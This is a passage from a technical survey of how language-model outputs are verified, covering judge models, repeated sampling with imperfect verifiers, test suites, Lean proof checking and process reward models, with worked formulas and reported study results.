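Another approach is to get more information out of one judging model. A judge usually writes its score as a single token, such as 4 or 5 out of 5, so two candidates often tie. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 4 a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.7, while a less confident 5 might come out at 4.55.

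One study tested three ways to improve a judge that scores trajectories, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the successful trajectory higher.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 score levels instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 repeated evaluations instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
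| 3 separate criteria instead of any one of them | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria are whether the trajectory meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of errors. Repeating the evaluation averages out random variation but does not remove consistent bias, so each additional evaluation helps less.

One case shows that a finer score can help a system choose between answers but can also hide a useful warning. A judge compared two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which was correct. In 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, it tied the attempts 88 times and preferred the correct one 12 times. Averaging over 20 score levels eliminated the ties and ranked the correct attempt higher 77 times, but ranked the wrong one higher the other 23 times. This is better for a system that must choose, since breaking the 88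 ties by coin toss would give the right choice only about 56 times in total. However, a system allowed to return nothing could have used the ties as a warning.

With all three changes, Kwok and colleagues used the judge to select from five trajectories that GPT-5.5 wrote for each Terminal-Bench task. Single-attempt accuracy was 83.1%, selected accuracy was 86.5% and coverage was 92.1%, so the judge recovered 3.4 of the 9 available points, or 38%. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so this gain is three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, they drew one candidate from each of three models, and selection raised accuracy from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, with coverage at 84.4%. Selection therefore recovered 25% of the available improvement, and its accuracy was only 1.4 points higher than that of always using Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models.

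Gains were larger where single attempts failed more often. With 20 candidates per task from a weaker Terminal-Bench setup, comparing all pairs raised accuracy from 52.6% to 67.4%. These results support the idea that a verifier can be less capable than the generator, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is older and smaller than GPT-5.5. But on the two coding benchmarks with reported coverage, verification achieved less than half of the available improvement.

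### When checking a fact is no easier than recalling it

Factual questions often require a model only to have learned the answer, not to work it out, so it may not be obvious why a yes/no question about the date of a battle should be easier than giving the date. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, liken the difference to recalling a name versus picking it from a list. They distinguish this factual gap from the computational one and from an aesthetic one, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it.

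To control what the models had seen, researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a fictional disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They fine-tuned eight open models from four families on these sentences and tested them throughout training. At first, the models could neither verify nor produce the facts. Every model learned to verify them before it could produce them, and more training usually closed this gap. Training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

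Better retention also had a drawback. When the researchers replaced a fact's answer and continued training, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Such a verifier would approve an outdated answer that the same model would no longer produce.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, about the scores of basketball games from 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. These percentages are not directly comparable, because random guessing would get half of yes/no questions right but almost no basketball scores. The wrong scores were also ones the researchers had altered, and the model may find its own mistakes harder to reject. The researchers did not test whether best-of-N would improve its answers. On stock prices,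 which are much more widely published, OpenAI's and Google's models each exceeded 90% accuracy, but on lottery numbers they did not fully reach the third stage for any year.

These stages may explain an earlier negative result. Song and colleagues found no gap for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, and reported that most models failed to improve themselves on information retrieval. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen these facts often enough for both abilities to converge. This is plausible but untested, and a model that had seen the facts too rarely to develop either ability would also show no gap. The two studies also measure different things. If a model gives the same answer to a question every time, filtering its samples cannot improve its accuracy, even if it would do well on yes/no questions about other answers.

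West and colleagues documented tasks on which models generate answers better than they verify them, and called this the "generative AI paradox". Davidson and colleagues, who discuss this work, regard these tasks as a different class from factual recall and leave open why verifying is harder there.

If no useful verifier is available, a developer can use the computation to improve the generator instead. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, a model invents practice problems related to a hard programming problem and trains on them before attempting the original. With a verifier that accepted everything, this training raised average accuracy over eight attempts by 35 percentage points. Its advantage over methods that depend on a verifier shrank as the verifier became stronger, and it did not help when the model initially had almost no chance of writing a correct answer.

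### What a positive gap guarantees

A positive gap in Song and colleagues' sense means selection improves the average output, but it is only weak evidence that an accepted output is correct. Suppose 30% of a generator's outputs are correct, and a verifier accepts 40% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones. Filtering raises accuracy to 33%, so the gap is positive, but two-thirds of the accepted outputs are wrong.

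The gap is even less informative when bad outputs are rare, as they usually are for a safety filter. Suppose a generator produces 100 bad outputs in 10,000, and two verifiers each accept every good output. The first verifier catches 50 of the bad outputs and the second catches 99. Filtering raises the share of good outputs from 99% to 99.5% with the first and to 99.99% with the second. The gaps differ by only about half a percentage point, but the first verifier lets through 50 times as many bad outputs. These catch rates also may not hold for another generator, particularly one whose mistakes the verifier shares.

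## How far can repeated sampling go when the verifier makes mistakes?

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on accuracy that extra sampling cannot raise. For a given prompt, the ceiling depends on the generator's success rate $p$, the rate $\tau$ at which the verifier accepts correct answers, and the rate $f$ at which it accepts wrong ones.

### The accuracy of an accepted answer

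On any one draw, the generator writes a correct answer that the verifier accepts with probability $\tau p$, and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts with probability $f(1-p)$. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, 95% of accepted answers are correct. If it is right 10% of the time, the figure is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or 67%, and if it is right 1% of the time, only 15%. The formula does not include the number of samples, so drawing more does not change these percentages.

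Dividing the probability of a correct accepted answer by that of a wrong one gives the odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\tau}{f}.$$

When this verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct rise by a factor of 18. At $p = 0.1$, 67% of accepted answers are correct. Eliminating false rejections would raise that figure only to 69%, but halving false acceptances would raise it to 80%. Reaching 99% would require a verifier that accepts about one in a thousand wrong answers.

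Iyengar extends the formula to a system that draws N candidates, returns one of the accepted ones at random, and returns nothing if the verifier accepts none. With $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$ as the chance that a single draw passes, the system returns a correct answer with probability

$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

The table applies this to the example with $p = 0.1$.

| Draws | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Nothing | Coverage |
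|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 41.0% |
| 20 | 63.0% | 31.5% | 5.5% | 87.8% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Additional draws replace abstentions with answers, always at a ratio of two correct to one wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) concludes that useful sampling has no limit when a verifier can pick out the correct answer. By the formula, that requires $f$ to be practically zero.

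### What the formula assumes

The formula for N draws assumes that, for a given prompt, the candidates are independent and all have the same three rates. This assumption fails if later attempts build on earlier ones, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers may also bias the predictions. The verifier's mistakes can be related to the generator's, as long as $f$ is the acceptance rate for this generator's own wrong answers, since another generator's mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

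The rates also differ between prompts, and averaging them before applying the formula overestimates the ceiling. Suppose a generator succeeds 10% of the time on half of its tasks and 90% of the time on the rest. With the same verifier, the ceilings are 67% and 99%, which average 83%. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 50% would give 95%.

### Weaker models and incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling for programs in a study first released in 2024 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Besides HumanEval and HumanEval+, they used MBPP, a second set of short programming exercises, and its extended version, MBPP+. They again used the original tests as the verifier and the larger suites as the truth. For most models, they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

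Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger test suites more often. One model, asked for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list, wrote one that also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. In many cases, a weaker model's accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so the weaker model could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many programs it wrote.

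Iyengar analysed the same HumanEval data and found an apparently opposite pattern. The original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because Iyengar reports $f$, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose GPT-4o succeeded 90% of the time and Vicuna 10% (invented figures), and the tests accepted every correct program. About 97% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 88% of Vicuna's, because GPT-4o would write far fewer wrong programs.

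Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, each with one fixed threshold. Under 16 of the reward models, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, this happened under only nine, about as many as expected by chance. A developer can make this correction when the verifier gives a numerical score, but a fixed test suite has no threshold to reset.

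Stroebl and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably solve most of these exercises at the first attempt. Their comparisons between models are therefore dated, but the formula behind the ceiling is not. The effect also came largely from tasks with poor tests. The human-written tests rejected no correct programs, but tests written by a language model might behave differently.

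### When another attempt does more harm than good

A wrong program that passes its tests may be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave 1 point for accepting a correct program and 0 for accepting none, and they deducted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for accepting a wrong one. They assumed that computation was free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, because the expected harm from a wrong program outweighed the expected benefit of a correct one.

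This result depends on a mixture of tasks. On a single task, every new attempt has the same chances of producing a correct or a wrong accepted program, so the system should sample until a program passes if the expected gain is positive, and never start if it is negative. With a mixture, easy tasks tend to produce an accepted program within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves 58% of tasks with probability 0.87 per attempt and the rest with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of incorrect ones. The table shows the chances at each attempt if the tests have rejected all earlier attempts.

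| Attempt | Task is easy | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. With a penalty of 1 point, the system should stop after two attempts, and with a penalty of 2, after one. Real models varied more. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when penalties were low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

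*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more errors among those that had taken more attempts. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and has passed about one attempt in 50, false acceptances could account for half of the passes. Judging models underestimated these errors, so a developer who used one to audit the verifier would have been too confident in the accepted answers.

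### What stricter thresholds can achieve

If a verifier returns a score, raising the acceptance threshold can reduce false acceptances. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on $p$ and the verifier's ROC curve. The formula for accepted answers depends on the ratio $\tau/f$. The ROC curve plots $\tau$ against $f$, so this ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen threshold's point on the curve.

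As the threshold rises, both rates fall towards zero and the ratio approaches the slope of the curve at the origin, $m$. If both rates do reach zero together, the accuracy of rejection sampling approaches

$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, a slope of 18 gives 67%, while a slope of 200 gives 96%. If some threshold passes correct answers but no wrong ones, accuracy can reach 100%. Best-of-N has the same limit, because with a very large N the winner comes from the very top of the score range, which is the only part that a very strict threshold accepts.

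Before that limit, rejection sampling has an advantage over best-of-N at the same average number of draws. With a perfect verifier and a probability $p = 0.1$ that each draw is correct, rejection sampling takes ten draws on average and always returns a correct answer, while best-of-10 finds one only 65% of the time. This is because rejection sampling continues until it finds a correct answer, whereas best-of-N always takes N draws.

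Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is never worse than best-of-N for the same average compute if the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. The curve is concave when answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct as answers with lower scores. Under the same condition, best-of-N cannot lose accuracy as N grows. Real reward models may not meet this condition, because they sometimes give their highest scores to wrong answers. Rejection sampling is also harder to run in parallel, and developers can control how much compute it uses only indirectly, through the threshold.

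Dorner and colleagues used Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and verifiers. For a few individual questions, they scored 1,000 responses each, and the formulas closely predicted the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-N. They estimated the ROC curves from the same responses they used to simulate the methods, so this tests the formulas but not whether they can forecast accuracy on new samples. On the full GSM8K and MATH-500 sets, they capped rejection sampling at 25 draws and counted an abstention as a mistake. Rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, but best-of-N caught up at larger ones.

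Results at small budgets do not show where accuracy will level off. A lenient threshold needs few samples because the verifier accepts almost everything, which places it near the top-right corner of the ROC curve, but the limit depends on the bottom-left corner. A verifier can be good at discarding obvious failures and poor at telling the best answers apart, or the reverse. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same accuracies at small budgets are compatible with a limit anywhere from zero to 100%. Even if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling results at small budgets usually cannot distinguish a verifier that will improve accuracy no further from one that will eventually raise it to 100%. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy with up to three candidates, then diverged.

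Which verifier works better can also depend on the task. Iyengar tested choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score against using judging models to accept or reject candidates. On MATH-500, choosing the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, while the judges gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing the highest score gave about 43%, which was lower than the accuracy of a single call to a judge.

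### The cost of staying close to the generator

A developer may also want to limit how far selection moves the output distribution from the generator's. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* analyses such a limit, which it calls a coverage constraint, though "coverage" here does not mean the chance of finding a correct candidate. The constraint sets a maximum, $\beta$, on the average ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability under the generator, the measure that Huang and colleagues used.

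In the example with $p = 0.1$, the verifier accepts 13.5% of draws. Uncapped rejection sampling multiplies the probability of each accepted output by 1/0.135, or 7.4, so it exceeds any limit below 7.4. With a limit of 2, even the best use of this verifier gives an accuracy of only 32%, and 52% of the returned outputs are ones the verifier rejected. A perfect verifier would reach 40% under the same limit. A system kept this close to the generator's distribution therefore cannot withhold every rejected output unless it can also return nothing.

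The analysis measures the gap between the accuracy of verifier-guided sampling and the best possible accuracy under each limit. Loosening the limit widens this gap at first, because a perfect verifier would make better use of the extra freedom. In a middle range, the gap can narrow if the verifier accepts few outputs and makes few mistakes. It finally levels off, in the example at 33 percentage points, the difference between the 67% ceiling and perfect accuracy. The paper concludes that methods based on rejection sampling suit tight limits, provided they deliberately let some rejected outputs through, and that best-of-N suits loose limits.

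### Dividing a budget between sampling and checking

Spending more computation on checking may reduce errors, but it leaves less for generating candidates. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studied this trade-off for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, using a generative verifier that can check the same solution repeatedly. As the budget grew, it was best to increase both the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution, but to increase the number of solutions faster. Iyengar gives the fitted exponents as 0.57 and 0.39, so a budget ten times as large calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

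*NOVA* (2026) uses a simplified model in which false acceptances fall steadily as checking increases. In that model, more computation should go to checking when wrong candidates are common, new correct ones are rare, or the verifier initially accepts many wrong ones. But repeated checks can make the same mistake. Iyengar replaced one call to a randomly chosen judging model with a majority vote over nine calls. On MATH-500, acceptance rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio of these rates, $\tau/f$, fell slightly, and the system's accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the extra calls reduced false acceptances by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

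Checking can hurt if the system has only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent resolved 32.5% of issues without a filter but only 25.1% when a judging model filtered its patches, because a rejected correct patch had no replacement. Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure, so blocking a wrong patch doesn't raise the score. If releasing a wrong patch did as much harm as releasing a correct one did good, this filter would probably be worthwhile, because it rejected 23% of correct patches and, if it was better than chance, a larger share of the wrong ones, which were more common.

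Iyengar's own method estimates the generator's and verifier's rates from a small set of labelled tasks, then chooses how to divide the budget. In each setting, some version of it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because small budgets did not cover even one sample from it. The method's estimates may be wrong for a different generator or different tasks.

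### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers seem to avoid the ceiling. If $f = 0$, every accepted answer is correct, and a generator with any chance of writing a valid proof will eventually produce one. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument for this reason. Sampling can still take impractically long if valid proofs are rare.

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, not the question the user asked. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks for faulty statements on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, many of them about possible problems or about copies of the same exercise. In 398 cases, the checks certified a defect, such as a theorem with a counterexample or assumptions that contradict each other. Contradictory assumptions allow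 Lean to prove anything.

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, but the software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20, a bug let one Lean command report success without a properly checked proof, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on that bug. Developers have since fixed it and released a stricter checking tool.

A wrong translation can be hard to spot. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. A correct translation states that for some point $x$ in the set, the function's value is at least as high as at every point $y$. Swapping "some $x$" and "every $y$" gives the claim that for every point $y$, some point $x$ has a value at least as high, which is trivially true because $x$ can be $y$. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof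 of this claim, but that proof would not show that the function attains a maximum. Omitting "nonempty" makes the theorem false, so no correct proof of the original could pass.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) detects some of these errors by looking for problems that have one correct answer but for which Lean accepts proofs of two. Lean accepted two answers for 1.8% of 626 problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. For translations by open models, some of which started from a wrong answer, Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of statements and two for 5.4%. The 1.8% and 5.4% figures are lower bounds on the error rate, since a wrong translation may allow only one answer.

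Translation into a formal language can also repair the mistakes that a verifier is supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful to the student's meaning for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system corrected a small error that prevented the Lean statement from compiling, such as a missing matrix transpose, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. The system may then accept a step that the student got wrong, even though Lean checked the translation correctly.

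The same thing can happen to a whole proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a true claim, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, along with a proof that factorised the expression incorrectly. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model found the right factors and returned a valid proof, so the checker certified the claim but not the argument they had submitted.

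Bastounis and colleagues also examined OpenAI's announced proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but the paper's lemmas and arguments still need ordinary peer review.

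## How does a process reward model score unfinished reasoning?

A process reward model (PRM) checks an unfinished solution by judging its individual steps. It reads the problem and the steps written so far, then gives the latest step a score, usually between 0 and 1. What the score means depends on how developers labelled the training steps, and researchers use the name PRM for models that estimate at least three different things.

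### Three meanings of a step score

A step score can estimate correctness (whether the step contains an error), success probability (how likely a model is to reach the right final answer if it continues from this step), or progress (how much the step changed the success probability).

Suppose three boxes of 12 eggs each arrive, 5 eggs break, and a generator must work out how many are whole. It starts with an 80% chance of reaching the right answer, 31. The table shows one solution scored in all three ways, using invented probabilities.

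| Step | Correct? | Success probability | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We need the number of whole eggs. | Yes | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2. Three boxes hold 3 × 12 = 38 eggs. | No | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 3. Checking: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36, so there were 36 eggs. | Yes | 0.95 | +0.65 |
| 4. 36 − 5 = 31 eggs are whole. | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Step 1 is correct but makes no progress. Step 2 is wrong, but the generator recovers from it 30% of the time, so its success probability is well above zero. Step 3 makes the most progress, but only because it repairs step 2.

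If $V_i$ is the success probability after step $i$, progress is $A_i = V_i - V_{i-1}$, and over a whole solution of $n$ steps the progress adds up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i = V_n - V_0,$$

which is 0.20 in the example. All candidates for a prompt start from the same $V_0$, so ranking complete solutions by total progress gives the same order as ranking them by final success probability. Progress adds information only when a program has to compare unfinished solutions.

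*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) recommends scoring unfinished reasoning by its probability of success plus a multiple of its progress, meaning how much the latest step changed that probability. In the paper's example, a program that keeps the prefixes with the highest success probability retains a step that lowered the probability by 0.05, because that prefix was already promising. It drops a step that raised the probability by 0.20 from a worse starting point.

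Success probability and progress also depend on which model continues the solution, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any prefix and a very weak one from almost none, so with either, most steps seem to make no progress. One prover they tested takes the best of K continuations by the generator. If each continuation succeeds with probability $V$ and the final answers can be checked perfectly, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-V)^K$. A step that raises $V$ from 0.05 to 0.15 then counts as progress of 0.29 with K = 4, but only 0.006 with K = 100. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), which reimplements the method, uses K = 4.

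### Labels from people

In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid for PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to check, positive if it also moved towards the solution, and negative otherwise. The labels therefore mix correctness with a person's impression of progress, but Lightman and colleagues then counted neutral steps as positive, so the merged label mostly measures correctness.

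The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Most of the model-written solutions they checked had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM). These were chosen because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM replaced the human labellers, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

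For most of the dataset, labelling stopped at the first negative step, so a labeller would mark step 2 of the egg solution as negative and never reach the repair. *AutoPRM* (2024) follows an older convention from Uesato and colleagues, which marks everything after the first significant error as incorrect, including a repair. The labelling rules of *VersaPRM* (2025) explicitly allow a step that corrects an earlier mistake to be labelled good. PRMs trained under these conventions would learn different scores for step 3.

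The PRM of Lightman and colleagues selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems when choosing among 1,860 candidates for each. On newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per problem, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had very different training data, but in a more controlled comparison, small models trained on identical solutions still did better with step labels than with outcome labels. Current models solve such problems much more easily, so these accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but developers still train on PRM800K.

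### Labels from sampled completions

Because human labels are expensive, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic estimate of success probability. For each prefix, a language model writes N completions, and a program compares their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share of completions that are right. The hard label is 1 if any of them is right:

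$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \mathbf{1}[\,a_j = a^* \text{ for some } j\,].$$

Wang, Li and colleagues used N = 8 completions per step, which gives a rough estimate of the true success probability V. The standard error of the soft label is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/N}$, or 0.18 when V is one half. Estimating progress means subtracting one such estimate from another, which raises the error to 0.25. Halving these errors takes four times as many completions, which for a ten-step solution means 320 instead of 80.

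The hard label equals 1 with probability $1-(1-V)^N$. Step 2 of the egg solution, with $V = 0.30$, would therefore be labeled correct 94% of the time. The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct prefix, the label is 0 in 66% of cases. Sampling more completions makes this mistake rarer but the first one more common.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried requiring a larger share of the eight completions to succeed in order to label a step correct. Their process reward models got worse as the requirement rose, so they recommend labelling a step wrong only if every completion fails.

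*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for writing software tests. It instead compares each prefix's success rate with that of the previous prefix, which brings the label closer to measuring progress. When people reviewed 450 step labels in its evaluation set, they corrected 46, or about 10%. They may have let some mistakes stand because they were reviewing existing labels rather than writing their own.

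### Labels from judges and proof checkers

A language model can judge the correctness of each step directly, but its reliability varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for a system that searches for documents to answer questions, using labels from the open model QwQ-32B. The researchers labelled 50 trajectories themselves and agreed with 84% of QwQ-32B's step labels. They also compared its labels with a frontier model's by calculating Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. For those steps, the judge had to decide whether a thought added useful information, which is more subjective than whether a calculation is right.

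*LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into the language of the proof checker Lean, then takes the step's label from Lean's result. An error in translation can therefore produce a wrong label. In one of the paper's examples, the mathematics was sound, but the step was labeled "incorrect" because the translation named a library theorem in a form that Lean did not accept.

Researchers can also check one kind of label against another. Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions both with sampled completions and with a judge, and kept a solution only if both methods put the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of the data.

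### Step scores from final answers

Some methods derive step scores from a model that has only learned from final answers. An implicit reward model, as described earlier, scores a solution by comparing its probability after training with its probability before. The logarithm of a solution's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score divides exactly among the steps:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i} r_i, \qquad r_i = \beta \sum_{t \in \text{step } i} \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

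An implicit PRM uses $r_i$ as the score of step $i$. These scores add up exactly to the solution's total score, but the training loss depends only on that total. Moving a point from one step to another leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly tie a low score to the faulty step.

Other methods track how an outcome reward model's score changes as the solution grows. V and colleagues describe AutoCV, which uses the change in the outcome model's confidence after each step as a training label for a process reward model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies steps directly by the change in score, without training a separate process reward model.

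### Combining the scores

To choose between complete solutions, a program needs one score for each. If $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product of the $p_i$ is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Another option is to use the lowest $p_i$, which is the score of the weakest step. A solution with ten steps that all score 0.9 has a product of 0.35, while one with three steps that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 has a product of 0.41. The product therefore ranks the short solution higher despite its doubtful step, while the minimum ranks the long one higher. Lightman and colleagues noted this bias against long solutions but found little difference in accuracy, with 78.2% for the product and 77.6% for the minimum.

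If the scores are success probabilities, multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. The egg solution, which reaches the right answer despite containing a mistake, would get a product of 0.23, a minimum of 0.30 and a last score of 1.00. The last score reflects the right answer, and the minimum reflects the mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score selected answers best for PRMs trained on sampled completions, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

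One study found that four published process reward models (PRMs) gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in over 40% of solutions. When a solution's score was the product or minimum of its step scores, these PRMs behaved much like outcome reward models.

### Testing whether a PRM can find the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has become a standard test of step scoring. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. A verifier must locate the first error in each solution or report that there is none. The test ignores steps after that error because a step that follows validly from a false premise is hard to classify.

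Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution until three of them agreed. If no three of five experts agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the test lacks many of the cases that are hardest to judge.

Let $a$ be the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first error, and $b$ the share of correct solutions that it clears. The test reports their harmonic mean, called F1:

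$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A verifier that approves every solution gets an F1 of zero because it finds no errors. One process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95% of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, but found only 4% of the first errors, for an F1 of 7.7%.

Using a PRM that returns numbers also requires choosing a threshold, the score below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on the school arithmetic problems. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar test for logical and scientific reasoning, tunes it on 40 solutions from each field. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. The published results therefore depend on the threshold as well as the PRM.

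On hard problems, a completion that reaches the right answer is poor evidence that the steps before it were sound, which makes labels based on final answers less reliable. Among the annotated solutions with the right answer, 3.5% of those to school arithmetic problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different labels. The table gives each model's average F1 on ProcessBench and its average accuracy when choosing among eight solutions on seven other benchmarks.

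| Source of labels | Training solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9% | 64.3% |
| Sampled completions (their own data) | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| Judging model (their own data) | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |

The judge's labels and the labels from sampled completions cover the same 860,000 solutions, so those two methods can be compared directly. The human labels cover different problems, with solutions from a different generator. Human labels were clearly best for finding errors but no better for choosing answers, and none of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 is scored only on the final answer, so a PRM can lose accuracy when it correctly gives a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

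Filtering the data for agreement between the judge and the completions gave much better PRMs. The 72-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 78.3% and a best-of-8 accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 38.9% and 68.9% for an outcome reward model of the same size. Step labels greatly improved error detection but added only 0.4 points when choosing among complete solutions.

### PRMs that write a critique first

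Many newer PRMs are generative, meaning they write an analysis of a step before giving a verdict. The probability they assign to the verdict word can serve as a score.

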